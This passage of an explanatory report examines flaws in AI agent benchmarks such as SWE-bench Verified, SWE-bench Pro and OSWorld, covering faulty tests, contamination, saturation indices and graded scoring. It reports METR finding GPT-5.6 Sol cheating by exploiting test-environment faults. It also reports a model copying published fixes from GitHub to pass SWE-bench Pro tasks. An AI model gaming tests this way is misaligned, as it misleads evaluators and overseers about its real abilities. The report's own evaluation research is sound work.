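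Errors in OSWorld, by contrast, made agents' scores too low. Thirteen of its 46 tasks in the Chrome browser no longer worked because the live websites had changed since the benchmark came out. Zhu and colleagues found that this lowered a leading open-source agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 points. Across all 369 OSWorld tasks, the 13 broken ones can lower an agent's score by at most 3.5 points.

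### SWE-bench Verified, too harsh and too lenient at once

SWE-bench Verified was itself an attempt to fix faulty tests. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that 93 developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and flagged 61.1 percent for tests that could reject valid solutions. They discarded 68.3 percent of the tasks, and OpenAI, which ran the project, published 500 of the rest in August 2024.

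By February 2026, the top score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them:

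- In 35.5 percent, the tests demanded a particular way of writing the fix. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so a solution that calls it anything else fails.
- In 18.8 percent, the tests checked for extra work. One task describes a single bug in a mathematics program, but its tests come from a repair that fixed three.
- The remaining 5.1 percent had other faults.

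The 59.4 percent figure applies only to problems that o3 often failed, and amounts to 82 problems, or about 16 percent of the benchmark. If all 82 rejected every reasonable fix, a perfect programmer who never guessed the missing details would score about 84 percent, and the best models were already close to that.

GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them requires a new setting called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't clearly ask for. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a setting around version 4.1.

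To look for more contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task over 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini did so when given only a task's ID number. Some of the other examples are weaker evidence. In one, a hint almost gave away the fix to GPT-5.2, although the model also supplied a password check that the hint didn't mention. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks showed strong contamination, so the audit can't show how many points contamination added to scores. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), which introduces a newer benchmark with 76 of its 100 tasks kept private, cites research by Liang and colleagues in which leading models reproduced SWE-bench fixes far more often than comparable code from elsewhere.

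Strict tests and contamination make each other worse. If a test requires a detail that the description leaves out, it rewards an agent that remembers the original fix over one that reasons well from the description. GPT-5.2's 31 unlikely successes add 6.2 points to its benchmark score, although it may have guessed some of the details or inferred them from the surrounding code.

Aggarwal and Hu, at Purdue University, independently checked for overly strict tests. They gave each task's description and tests to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. On 206 tasks where the answer was already known from earlier evidence, the two models together caught 89 percent of the overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4 percent of the sound ones. The models flagged 23 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The top 30 entries on the leaderboard solved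 an average of 31 percent of the flagged tasks, compared with 88 percent of the others.

Flagged tasks could simply be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the tests and regraded 2,186 patches (proposed code changes) that had failed them. Sixty-one percent now passed. Because loosening any test lets some wrong patches pass, the researchers also forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29 percent of the failed patches then passed. Crediting all the patches that passed after loosening would add between 33 and 60 tasks to each of the top 30 scores, or about 7 to 12 points. Aggarwal and Hu treat this as an upper limit, because a patch may be wrong in the part that the looser test no longer checks.

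A project called SWE-ABS made the tests stricter and rejected about 20 percent of the top entries' patches that had previously passed. Suppose an agent passes 375 of the 500 tasks, or 75 percent. Looser tests would add 45 passes, the median gain, and stricter tests would remove 75, a fifth of the original passes. The agent would then have 345 passes, or 69 percent. Its score would fall by only six points even though the original tests misjudged 120 patches, so a roughly correct score can include many wrong verdicts. Either correction alone would have changed the rank of nearly all the top 30 entries.

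### SWE-bench Pro, the harder replacement

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI. Its 731 public tasks cover several programming languages, often require changes to several files, and come with written requirements as well as a problem description. The Center for AI Safety said in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it would also track the benchmark to get a clearer view of advanced coding ability.

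The best score then rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and estimated that about 30 percent of the public tasks were broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that an automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then examined each one inside its project, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. In a separate review, five engineers checked each of the same 286 tasks and found 249 broken, or 34.1 percent of the benchmark. Neither review covered the other 445 tasks, so both counts may be too low.

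The top model must have passed at least 105 of these broken tasks, because its score of 80.3 percent means about 587 passes and the engineers counted only 482 sound tasks. Weak tests that accept incomplete fixes explain some of these passes, but the engineers named them as the main problem in only 9.4 percent of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. The model probably passed many of the others by guessing, remembering or looking up what the tests checked for. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records.

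OpenAI had a stake in both audits, since the two benchmarks rank its models against its competitors' models. It chose which benchmarks to examine, and it selected the problems from SWE-bench Verified based on one of its own models' failures. But later checks found at least as many faults in SWE-bench Pro. Aggarwal and Hu's two judges flagged 35 percent of its tasks as too strict. One judge is an OpenAI model, but the other, Claude Opus 5.5, did as well alone as the pair did on the tasks with known answers. However, Aggarwal and Hu had no set of SWE-bench Pro tasks known to be sound, so the rate of false alarms on that benchmark is unknown.

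Scale AI had the opposite interest, in defending its benchmark, and still ended up repairing or removing 480 of the 731 tasks. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, sort them by their main defect:

| Main defect | Tasks repaired or removed | Usual effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty grading setup or environment | 247 | Lowers them |
| Tests require something the instructions omit | 141 | Lowers them |
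| Tests leave part of the work unchecked | 34 | Raises them |
| Instructions give away part of the solution | 22 | Raises them |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 15 | Lowers them |
| Other | 21 | Unclear |

The 480 tasks make up 66 percent of the benchmark, but that doesn't mean two-thirds of the grades were wrong. Many of the grading repairs only stopped the checker from running tests unrelated to the task, which could make it crash or time out. Changes to the instructions went through a stricter check. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, wrote code from the new instructions, and Dan and colleagues kept the change only if that code passed the hidden tests.

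On the 642 tasks that remain, Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4 percent. One group of 27 tasks with rewritten instructions includes 18 that every agent tested on the original version had failed. All the leading systems now solve 15 of those 18. Evidently, the models could already write the code, but the original instructions didn't make clear exactly what the tests required.

The 99.4 percent is probably somewhat too high. Dan and colleagues found some of the faults by looking at tasks that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 had failed, so they were more likely to repair faults that lowered either model's score than faults that affected only competing models. The original fixes are also older than the models, which may have memorized them.

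Dan and colleagues blocked the agents from looking up solutions during the test. In an earlier run with open internet access, one leading model had copied the published fix on 351 of the tasks it solved. Without access to GitHub, the site that hosts the projects, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 are worth nearly 16 points on the original benchmark. Like its predecessor, SWE-bench Pro had strict tests that lowered scores and leaked answers that raised them. Part of the climb from 23.3 to 80.3 percent may have come from agents getting better at finding leaked answers.

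### Wrong verdicts on computer-use tasks

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) checked whether desktop and web agents had really failed in 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks. Two language models reviewed every run, including the screenshots. Two groups of people then independently reviewed 104 of the runs, including all those the models disagreed on.

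| Benchmark | Failures reviewed | Correct work rejected | Broken task | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| All five | 150 | 16 | 7 | 15.3% |

One OSWorld task asks for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that has no battery. On WebArena, an agent correctly listed five book recommendations but failed because the checker compared its answer with a fixed text. The five AssistantBench tasks were broken because websites had changed or had blocked the agent, which also happened often on ClawBench.

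The 95 percent confidence interval for the overall rate runs from 10.4 to 22.0 percent, and the rates for single benchmarks are much less certain. For example, WorkArena's zero out of 24 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14 percent. The reviewers also disagreed. On the 104 runs that all four reviewed, one model flagged 7.7 percent of the verdicts as wrong, while one group of people flagged 20.2 percent. Without screenshots, one of the models flagged 8 cases of rejected correct work instead of 14, and the other flagged 6 instead of 10.

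Dong and colleagues reviewed only failures, so their results show that these are sometimes unfair but not that scores are too low overall. Zhu and colleagues had found that WebArena's scores were up to 5.2 percent too high because its checkers accepted some wrong answers.

The same error rate also lowers scores more on a hard benchmark, because agents fail more of its tasks. If 15.3 percent of failures are correct answers marked wrong, an agent that scores 80 percent should have scored about 83 percent, and one that scores 20 percent should have scored about 32 percent.

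### One model with three time horizons

A decision about how to score shortcuts can move a result much further than a few faulty tasks. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. It calculated the horizon in three ways:

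| How METR counted cheating attempts | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range its tasks can measure |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, even though the model and its attempts were the same. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes the model couldn't have done the task honestly, though it may never have tried, and counting it as a success assumes it could have. Leaving the attempts out avoids both of these doubtful assumptions but removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

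METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from other OpenAI test results and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. Readers who saw only the 270-hour figure would think AI had made an enormous leap, and neither that figure nor the 11.3-hour one shows on its own how much the result depends on a scoring rule.

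### How much of the gap faulty tests could explain

SWE-bench Pro allows a rough estimate of how much faulty tests affect the gap between benchmarks. Around the time it came out, the best agents passed about 75 percent of SWE-bench Verified and 23.3 percent of SWE-bench Pro, a gap of about 52 points. If 30 percent of the Pro tasks were broken and the agents passed none of them, they would have passed a third of the sound tasks, so the broken ones would account for about 10 points of the gap. Correcting the SWE-bench Verified score from 75 to 69 percent, as in the earlier example, would remove another six. Under these assumptions, faulty tests would explain about 16 of the 52 points. Contamination could explain more, but nobody has measured how much it added to the scores on SWE-bench Verified.

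The computer-use results are similar. If Dong and colleagues' overall error rate of 15.3 percent applied to both editions of OSWorld, Claude Opus 4.8 would rise from 83.5 to 86 percent on the short tasks and from 20.6 to about 33 percent on the long ones, shrinking the gap from 63 points to 53. The error rate on OSWorld 2.0 could be higher, since its developers found a possible mismatch between the agent's work and the checker in at least 31 percent of labelled runs. But Opus 4.8 earned only about 43 percent of the credit on the tasks it failed, so one or two bad checks per task can't explain most of its failures.

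Faulty tests may matter more for FeatureBench. Gemini 3 Pro did far better on it when it could see the tests in advance, and part of that gain may have come from details that the tests required but the instructions left out. Many SWE-bench Pro tasks had this flaw. Only a review of FeatureBench's instructions could show how much of the gain came from such details.

Long tasks are probably harder to grade accurately, because grading errors add up across tests as they do across the criteria for an office document. If each test had a 0.5 percent chance of requiring something unreasonable, correct work would fail about 4 percent of SWE-bench tasks, which have nine target tests each, and 33 percent of SWE-EVO tasks, which have 81. The real difference is probably smaller, because the faults in one task often have the same cause.

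The audits don't settle whether longer tasks have more faulty tests. Aggarwal and Hu flagged more of SWE-bench Pro than of SWE-bench Verified, and the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are longer, but developers had already thrown out most of the candidates for SWE-bench Verified. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examined 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a training collection in the same format that hadn't gone through that screening. It required proof that the tests rejected an actual alternative fix, and models from two companies confirmed such a fault in 963 tasks, or 43 percent. Careful screening may therefore affect the fault rate more than task length does.

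Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence that checkers are harder to write for complex environments. In their system, Veritas, a language model writes a checker from the task alone. They measured how well its verdicts agreed with the official ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement was 0.79 on a successor to τ-bench and 0.72 on SWE-bench Verified, but only 0.47 on Terminal-Bench, which has heavier environments. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because they had developed Veritas on tasks from the first two benchmarks. When Veritas did produce a checker, its mistakes were mostly rejections of correct work.

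Long tasks also take longer to check by hand. The most convincing check is for someone new to complete the task from the instructions alone, as Dan and colleagues' engineers did. At the median human times, one person would need about 12 hours to complete all 369 tasks in the first OSWorld, and more than 170 hours for the 108 in OSWorld 2.0.

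## When a benchmark stops telling models apart

Even a benchmark with no faulty tests can't help anyone choose between leading models once they all score about the same. SWE-bench Verified has reached this point. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined its public leaderboard from July 2026. Two entries tied for first place, each passing 396 of the 500 tasks, and six more were within 14 tasks of them. The top ten all passed the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51, so only the other 164 could affect their order.

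A fair comparison of two models ranked next to each other uses only the tasks that one passed and the other failed. In the top thirty, there were typically 61 such tasks per pair and the two scores differed by one task, so one model passed 31 of the 61 and the other passed 30. The lead would have to be about 15 tasks, or 3 points, for chance to be an unlikely explanation, and none of the 29 neighbouring pairs had a lead close to that.

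### An index built from five scores

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, propose a saturation index that anyone can calculate from a leaderboard. It compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the gap that chance alone might produce. With s₁ for the top score, s₅ for the fifth and n for the number of tasks, the calculation has four steps:

1. Effective test size = n^α, where α is 0.5 unless the analyst chooses otherwise.
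2. Standard error of the difference = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n^α].
3. R = (s₁ − s₅) / standard error.
4. S = exp(−R²).

S is near 1 when the top five scores are close together and near 0 when they are far apart. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation low from 0.01, moderate from 0.3, high from 0.7 and very high from 0.9.

For a benchmark with 500 tasks, a top score of 80 percent and a fifth-highest score of 77 percent, the effective size is the square root of 500, or about 22.4. The standard error is √[(0.16 + 0.177)/22.4], or 12.3 points. R is the 3-point gap between the scores divided by 12.3, or 0.24, and S is 0.94. The table shows how the result changes with α, the number of tasks and the scores.

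| Tasks | First and fifth scores | α | Effective size | Standard error | S | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 80% and 77% | 0.5 | 22 | 12.3 points | 0.94 | Very high |
| 500 | 80% and 77% | 1 | 500 | 2.6 points | 0.26 | Low |
| 50,000 | 80% and 77% | 0.5 | 224 | 3.9 points | 0.55 | Moderate |
| 108 | 20% and 17% | 0.5 | 10 | 17.0 points | 0.97 | Very high |

The exponent α is a matter of judgement. Setting it to 1 gives the ordinary standard error and moves the first benchmark from very high saturation to low. Akhtar and colleagues chose 0.5 because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise look unsaturated almost regardless of their scores. Their choice is reasonable for putting very different benchmarks on one scale, but poor for deciding whether two particular models are tied, since it treats 500 tasks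 as if they were 22.

The choice of standard error changes the result for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. The top five models' scores span 11.4 points. With the ordinary standard error, that gap is almost nine times what chance would typically produce. With α at 0.5, it is only 1.23 times, below the 1.96 that Akhtar and colleagues require before they call two scores different. They still present the benchmark as one that separates models well, which is correct on the ordinary calculation.

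Changing α barely affects the order of the benchmarks; the rank correlation between the results for α = 0.5 and α = 1 is 0.92. But only 18 percent of benchmarks keep the same label when α changes, so the index is better for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether any one is saturated. Even a label of low saturation doesn't mean that a benchmark can rank its top models. In the second row of the table, the three-point gap is only 1.16 standard errors, which an ordinary test would not find statistically significant.

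### Solved or stuck

The last row of the table has the highest index, although the best model fails four tasks in five. The formula uses only the gap between the scores and the standard error of that gap, so the index can be the same whether the leading models have nearly solved the test or all score low on it.

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated only if its top models are tied near its ceiling, and stagnant if they are tied well below it. The ceiling is usually unknown, so the index uses the best score so far in its place. This puts the top model at the ceiling by definition, so the requirement to be near the ceiling no longer excludes any benchmark.

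Two of Akhtar and colleagues' examples have almost the same index. On Math-500, a set of 500 maths problems, the top five models scored between 98.2 and 99.2 percent, which gives an index of 0.92. On LiveBench, whose developers regularly replace its questions, the top five were about one point apart at around 79 percent, which gives an index of 0.99. They describe LiveBench as stagnant, but its index is higher than Math-500's.

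A robot benchmark from November 2026 included one task that was too easy to tell models apart and one that was too hard. Artificial Analysis had nine models control a simulated humanoid robot. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) reports that all nine got full marks for walking through a warehouse without moving the packages, and none got a single item of laundry into a washing machine. Neither result helps a buyer choose a model. The warehouse task needs replacing, but the laundry task may become useful once models improve. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) gives a formula in which a task separates models best when its difficulty is close to their ability and contributes little when it is far above or below.

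If a benchmark is stagnant, its developers can wait for a model that scores well above the others, as reasoning models have done on some older tests. They should also check the tasks, because faults like the incomplete instructions in SWE-bench Pro can keep every model at the same low score.

### Why benchmarks saturate

To find out which benchmarks last, Akhtar and colleagues collected 60 that model developers report or researchers often cite, and 23 researchers recorded their age, size, format and origin. The saturation index was at least 0.7 for 29 of them, including 14 that scored at least 0.9. Age and number of tasks predicted saturation most consistently, with older benchmarks more saturated and larger ones less so. Keeping test questions private made no detectable difference.

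The figure of 29 includes stagnant benchmarks such as LiveBench, so it doesn't mean that models have mastered nearly half the tests. It also comes mostly from question-and-answer tests. Akhtar and colleagues included SWE-bench, τ-bench and two editions of Terminal-Bench, but their text-only study excludes OSWorld and other tests that use screenshots.

A looser definition gives a very different count. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, compared the best model with the middle one instead of the fifth, and found only four benchmarks with too small a gap to use. The two counts are compatible because a test can still separate a leading model from a mediocre one long after it has stopped separating the leaders. Liu and colleagues found the same on the full SWE-bench, where 24 systems scored from 0.2 to 52.6 percent on 2,294 tasks, and 14 of the 23 neighbouring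 pairs in the ranking differed by more than chance could explain.

The evidence for the predictors is weaker than the headline suggests. The effect of test size is partly built in, because the formula for the index includes the number of tasks. The same scores of 80 and 77 percent give an index of 0.94 with 500 tasks and 0.55 with 50,000. More tasks do make small differences easier to detect, but this follows from the arithmetic of sampling and can be shown without data from 60 benchmarks.

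A benchmark's age only weakly predicts saturation on its own. About 43 percent of the benchmarks released in the previous two years were saturated, compared with 55 percent of those more than five years old, but the trend isn't statistically significant. Age mattered more consistently in a statistical model that considered all the factors together. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers repeatedly optimise their models against the same benchmarks. That is plausible, but better models would catch up with older tests even if nobody optimised for them.

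The result on private tests is the easiest to misuse, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Suppose private benchmarks saturated half as often as public ones, 25 percent of the time instead of about 50. A sample of four would still contain two or more saturated benchmarks about a quarter of the time, and would then look no better than the public group. Akhtar and colleagues reject the idea that public benchmarks saturate faster, based on their data, but four cases are too few to rule out even a large benefit from keeping a test private.

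Private questions also stop models from memorising or looking up the answers, as one model did on SWE-bench Pro. A private test may saturate as quickly as a public one and still give a more accurate score.

Expert-written benchmarks appeared to last longer than crowdsourced ones. But the crowdsourced ones were older on average, and Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that age may explain part of the difference. They report less saturation in expert-written tests at comparable ages, which is some evidence of a real advantage. Age may also explain part of the apparent advantage of multilingual tests, which were on average 16 months younger than English-only ones.

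### Changing the set of tasks

Removing the tasks that every leading model passes widens the gaps between scores but doesn't make the models easier to tell apart. Liu and colleagues tried this on SWE-bench Verified by keeping only the 209 tasks that separated at least some of the top twenty. The spread of the top thirty grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points, and three neighbouring pairs changed places, but the number of pairs that differed by more than chance stayed at zero. Removing a task that two models both pass doesn't change how many more tasks one passes than the other. It only divides that difference by a smaller total.

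Adding more tasks of the same kind would eventually separate the top agents, but Liu and colleagues estimate that it would take about 26,000 to distinguish a typical pair with neighbouring ranks. The leading agents are good at the same things, and a stronger one passes most of the tasks that a weaker one passes, so the two would again both pass or both fail most new tasks. If the new tasks tended to favour one agent over the other, about 900 could be enough.

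Most developers instead build a harder benchmark. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends one on which the best models score between 0.1 and 10 percent at launch, and considers a benchmark already obsolete if they score 80 percent at launch. Ofir Press, a creator of SWE-bench, suggests even harder tasks, on which models would still score zero after becoming three times as good.

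Making the tasks extremely hard keeps a benchmark useful for longer, but it can't rank models at first, because a test on which every model scores zero is as uninformative as one on which they all score 100. The developers also can't easily tell an extremely hard task from an impossible one until some agent solves it.

### Scoring how well an agent did

In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) argue that much of the saturation comes from pass/fail scoring. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent has to speed up a slow database query. The test measures how long the new query takes, passes it if the time is below a threshold, and discards the measurement. An agent whose query barely passes gets the same score as one whose query is ten times as fast.

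Their alternative first checks that the result is valid. An invalid result scores zero. For a valid one, the score depends on where a measured quantity J, such as running time, lies relative to a baseline and a good reference solution:

score = log(J/J_base) / log(J_ref/J_base), with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 3.

Suppose a program takes 80 seconds and an expert's version takes 40. An agent whose version also takes 40 seconds scores 1. A version that takes 20 seconds scores 2, because the time has been halved twice, and one that takes 10 seconds scores 3. A version that takes 60 seconds scores 0.42. The logarithm gives each halving the same credit, and the maximum score keeps one extreme result from dominating the average. Without the logarithm, 5 percent of the tasks in one benchmark would contribute 79 percent of the total score.

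Dong and colleagues tested this on ALE-Bench, a set of 40 optimisation contests in which programs compete to find the best solution. They sorted the top ten models into tiers, putting models in the same tier if the test couldn't tell them apart. The contest scores gave three tiers. They then turned the same runs into passes and failures, with the median human contestant as the pass mark. Five models passed 39 of the 40 contests, and all ten fell into one tier.

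They then raised the pass mark to see whether a harder test would do as well as graded scoring. The table compares 46 models released by the end of 2025 with 95 released later.

| Scoring on the same 40 contests | Tiers in the earlier top ten | Tiers in the later top ten | Earlier models with zero on every contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass if better than the median human | 1 | 1 | 9% |
| Pass if better than the contest winner | 1 | 2 | 89% |
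| Six pass marks per contest | 2 | 3 | 0% |
| Graded score with a maximum of 3 | 2 | 3 | 0% |

The higher pass mark separates the newest models but puts almost all the earlier ones at zero, so it can't track progress from one group to the other. Graded scoring works for both groups. With only 40 contests, the difference between two tiers and three is uncertain, and Dong and colleagues had to estimate many of the release dates. The experiment also simulates only a stricter standard, while a real successor would bring new tasks too.

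The ALE-Bench result is strong evidence that pass/fail scoring can saturate a benchmark, but not that such scoring is why most agent benchmarks saturate. Dong and colleagues converted ALE-Bench, which was not a pass/fail test, into one in order to saturate it. On MLE-bench, a machine-learning benchmark that officially uses pass marks, the graded score produced three tiers, one fewer than the official score. On METR's tasks, only 3.7 percent of runs beat the human reference, so there was little extra performance to reward.

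The method also requires tasks whose results can be measured on a scale, not just marked right or wrong. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, 18 of the 89 tasks qualify, but none do in samples of 30 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 30 from OSWorld-Verified and 20 from a successor to τ-bench. For example, a fix for a crashing date form either works or doesn't, and an expense claim can't be more correct than the reference.

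Models that tie on passes can still differ greatly on a measured quantity such as speed. Dong and colleagues repeated 13 Terminal-Bench tasks, changing the tests only to print the measurement. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on passes. All their runs passed a task about calculating investment portfolios, but Opus 5's program was typically 10.9 times as fast as the original, while the other two models' programs were 1.3 times as fast. The evidence for an overall ranking is much weaker. Graded scoring separated only one pair of models that had tied on pass/fail, and that difference disappeared when only passing runs were compared.

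Unlike this approach, the partial scores of OSWorld 2.0 reward only progress towards a finished task. On ALE-Bench, partial credit up to the human reference still left the top ten in one tier, because the best models had already earned nearly all of that credit. On SWE-fficiency, where agents speed up existing software and most runs fall short of the expert, partial credit separated the models best. Developers of a hard new test would therefore do better to report partial scores first and add credit above the reference once agents start to exceed it.

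Evaluators can also learn from how a model reached a correct answer. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), researchers had a language model compare pairs of newer models' successful transcripts on tasks that the best earlier models had all solved. They used only these comparisons to predict how the newer models would do on harder tasks. Their error was 5.3 times smaller than if they had assumed every new model was as good as the average earlier one.

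That assumption is easy to beat, since new models are usually better than old ones. The predictions were also unreliable when a new type of model appeared. Judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models, which appeared in early 2025. In maths and science, the method failed to beat the simple assumption in four of ten periods. Transcripts can extend the use of an old test for a while, but they may fail when a new type of model arrives, which is when a good estimate is most valuable.

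### How long hard benchmarks have lasted

Developers quickly change which agent benchmarks they report or how they run them. Dong and colleagues read the reports that seven companies published with 57 flagship models, and found that only about a third of the agent results in a typical report could be compared with results for the same company's previous flagship. The others used a different benchmark, version, selection of tasks or harness.

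The table shows how far the best scores have risen on eight agent benchmarks that were hard when they came out, and what changed over the same period.

| Benchmark | Early score | Latest score | Changes in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | About 12.5%, 2024 | 80.9%, February 2026 | Tasks: 2,294 replaced by a screened set of 500. Harness: varies by entry |
| OSWorld | 12.2%, April 2024 | At least 83.5%, mid-2026 | Tasks: repaired in July 2025, usually 361 of 369 used. Harness: new tools and larger budgets |
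| SWE-bench Pro | 23.3% | 80.3% eight months later, then 99.4% | Tasks: 731 cut to a repaired 642 for the last score. Harness: looking up solutions blocked for the last score |
| Terminal-Bench | Below 65%, version 2.0 | 64.8%, version 4.0 | Tasks: harder ones in new versions |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5%, March 2026 | 62.7% or 99.9%, September 2026 | Harness: neutral for the lower score, with OpenAI's features for the higher |
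| OSWorld 2.0 | 20.6%, June 2026 | 44.3%, late 2026 | Same 108 tasks, metric and step limit; harness may differ |
| Agents' Last Exam | About 26%, 2026 | 45.9%, November 2026 | Tasks: revised, most recently from 147 to 122. Harness: varies by entry |
| AA-Briefcase | 3%, June 2026 | 1,811 Elo points, late 2026 | Metric: share of tasks with every criterion met, then a rating. Version: now 1.1 |

The first SWE-bench figure is from *The End of Code Review* (2026), which credits it to SWE-agent, an early harness. By late 2024 the best systems had passed 50 percent on SWE-bench Verified. Some of that rise came from better harnesses. Liu and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks, depending on which of nine harnesses it ran in. This wasn't a controlled experiment, because different teams built the harnesses at different times, but the range of 30 percentage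 points is more than three times the spread of the top thirty.

OSWorld's scores also come from different versions and setups. Xie and colleagues date its repaired version to July 2025 and ask developers to compare results only with others from that version. gentic.news lists a score of 82.8 percent for an earlier Anthropic model after a fix to its zoom tool and an eightfold increase in its output limit per turn. Qwen3.8-Max currently leads Steel.dev's list, based on results that its developer, Alibaba, published at the model's launch in August 2026.

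ARC-AGI-3 tests agents in unfamiliar interactive environments. The early score is the best that its developer, the ARC Prize Foundation, reported at launch. GPT-6 Astra achieved both later scores, according to Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

Terminal-Bench's headline score has stayed flat over a period in which agents got much better, because its later versions are harder. SWE-bench Pro's last figure overstates the progress agents made, because part of the jump from 80.3 to 99.4 percent came from repairing the tasks.

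The cleanest comparison is OSWorld 2.0, whose top score more than doubled on the same tasks within about half a year. Even there, readers have to check the metric. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) collected newer results in September, when the official leaderboard hadn't changed since June, but Yutori ranks agents by partial score. GPT-5.5 has 46.7 percent on that list, which looks better than the 44.3 percent in the table, but it completed only about 13 percent of the tasks.

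Scores on Agents' Last Exam can mislead in a similar way. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it claimed a 5.5-point lead over Claude Fable 5.2 on the benchmark's partial-credit measure, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered only 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine that used a fallback model. The real lead could be smaller if those nine tasks were unusually easy, or larger if they were unusually hard.

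With these caveats, top scores on a hard agent benchmark now seem to take between six months and two years to get close to the ceiling. That range is based on the four benchmarks in the table where top scores have got that close, and well-known tests may attract more effort than others.

### When saturation is good news

Developers build benchmarks hoping that models will eventually pass them, so saturation can simply mean that models have learned the task. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation neutral and consider it a problem only if high scores don't reflect mastery of the task.

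Several checks can help show whether high scores on a benchmark mean that models have mastered the skill it tests. The tasks have to represent that skill, and the checkers have to reject bad work. Someone should read the remaining failures and find that they come mostly from faulty tasks. The models should also pass on repeated attempts and on new tasks of the same kind, where memorised answers wouldn't help.

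The robots' warehouse walk meets some of these conditions, since all nine models succeeded in scenes they hadn't practised in. Small bug fixes are another good candidate. Of the 285 SWE-bench Verified tasks that all of the top ten agents passed, human annotators judged that 49 percent would take an engineer less than 15 minutes and none would take more than four hours. The tasks that none of the ten passed were longer on average. Agents that had really learned to make routine repairs would be expected to show this pattern, but contamination makes SWE-bench Verified a weaker test of this than new bugs would be.

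Once several models have mastered a skill, a buyer can choose between them on other grounds, such as cost. Six of the agents tied at the top of Terminal-Bench 2.0 record how much text they process. Dong and colleagues found that the typical amount per run varied sevenfold among them. For the four with known prices, the typical cost ranged from $0.44 to $2.47. If all of them do the job, someone running thousands of such tasks has good reason to pick the cheapest.

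A saturated test also remains useful as a minimum standard. If an agent's score drops from 98 to 85 percent in a new version, something has broken, and the developer can find out before customers do.

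## What benchmark scores say about real work

A benchmark score may not predict how useful an agent is in a job, even if the score is accurate and the benchmark still separates the best models. A benchmark usually gives the agent one attempt with nobody to ask for help, and the result is graded by a script or against a fixed list of criteria. At work, someone chooses which tasks to hand over, corrects the agent along the way and decides whether the result is good enough. Some of these differences make real work harder than a benchmark and others make it easier, so a score could overstate or understate how useful the agent is.

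### Would the maintainers accept the code?

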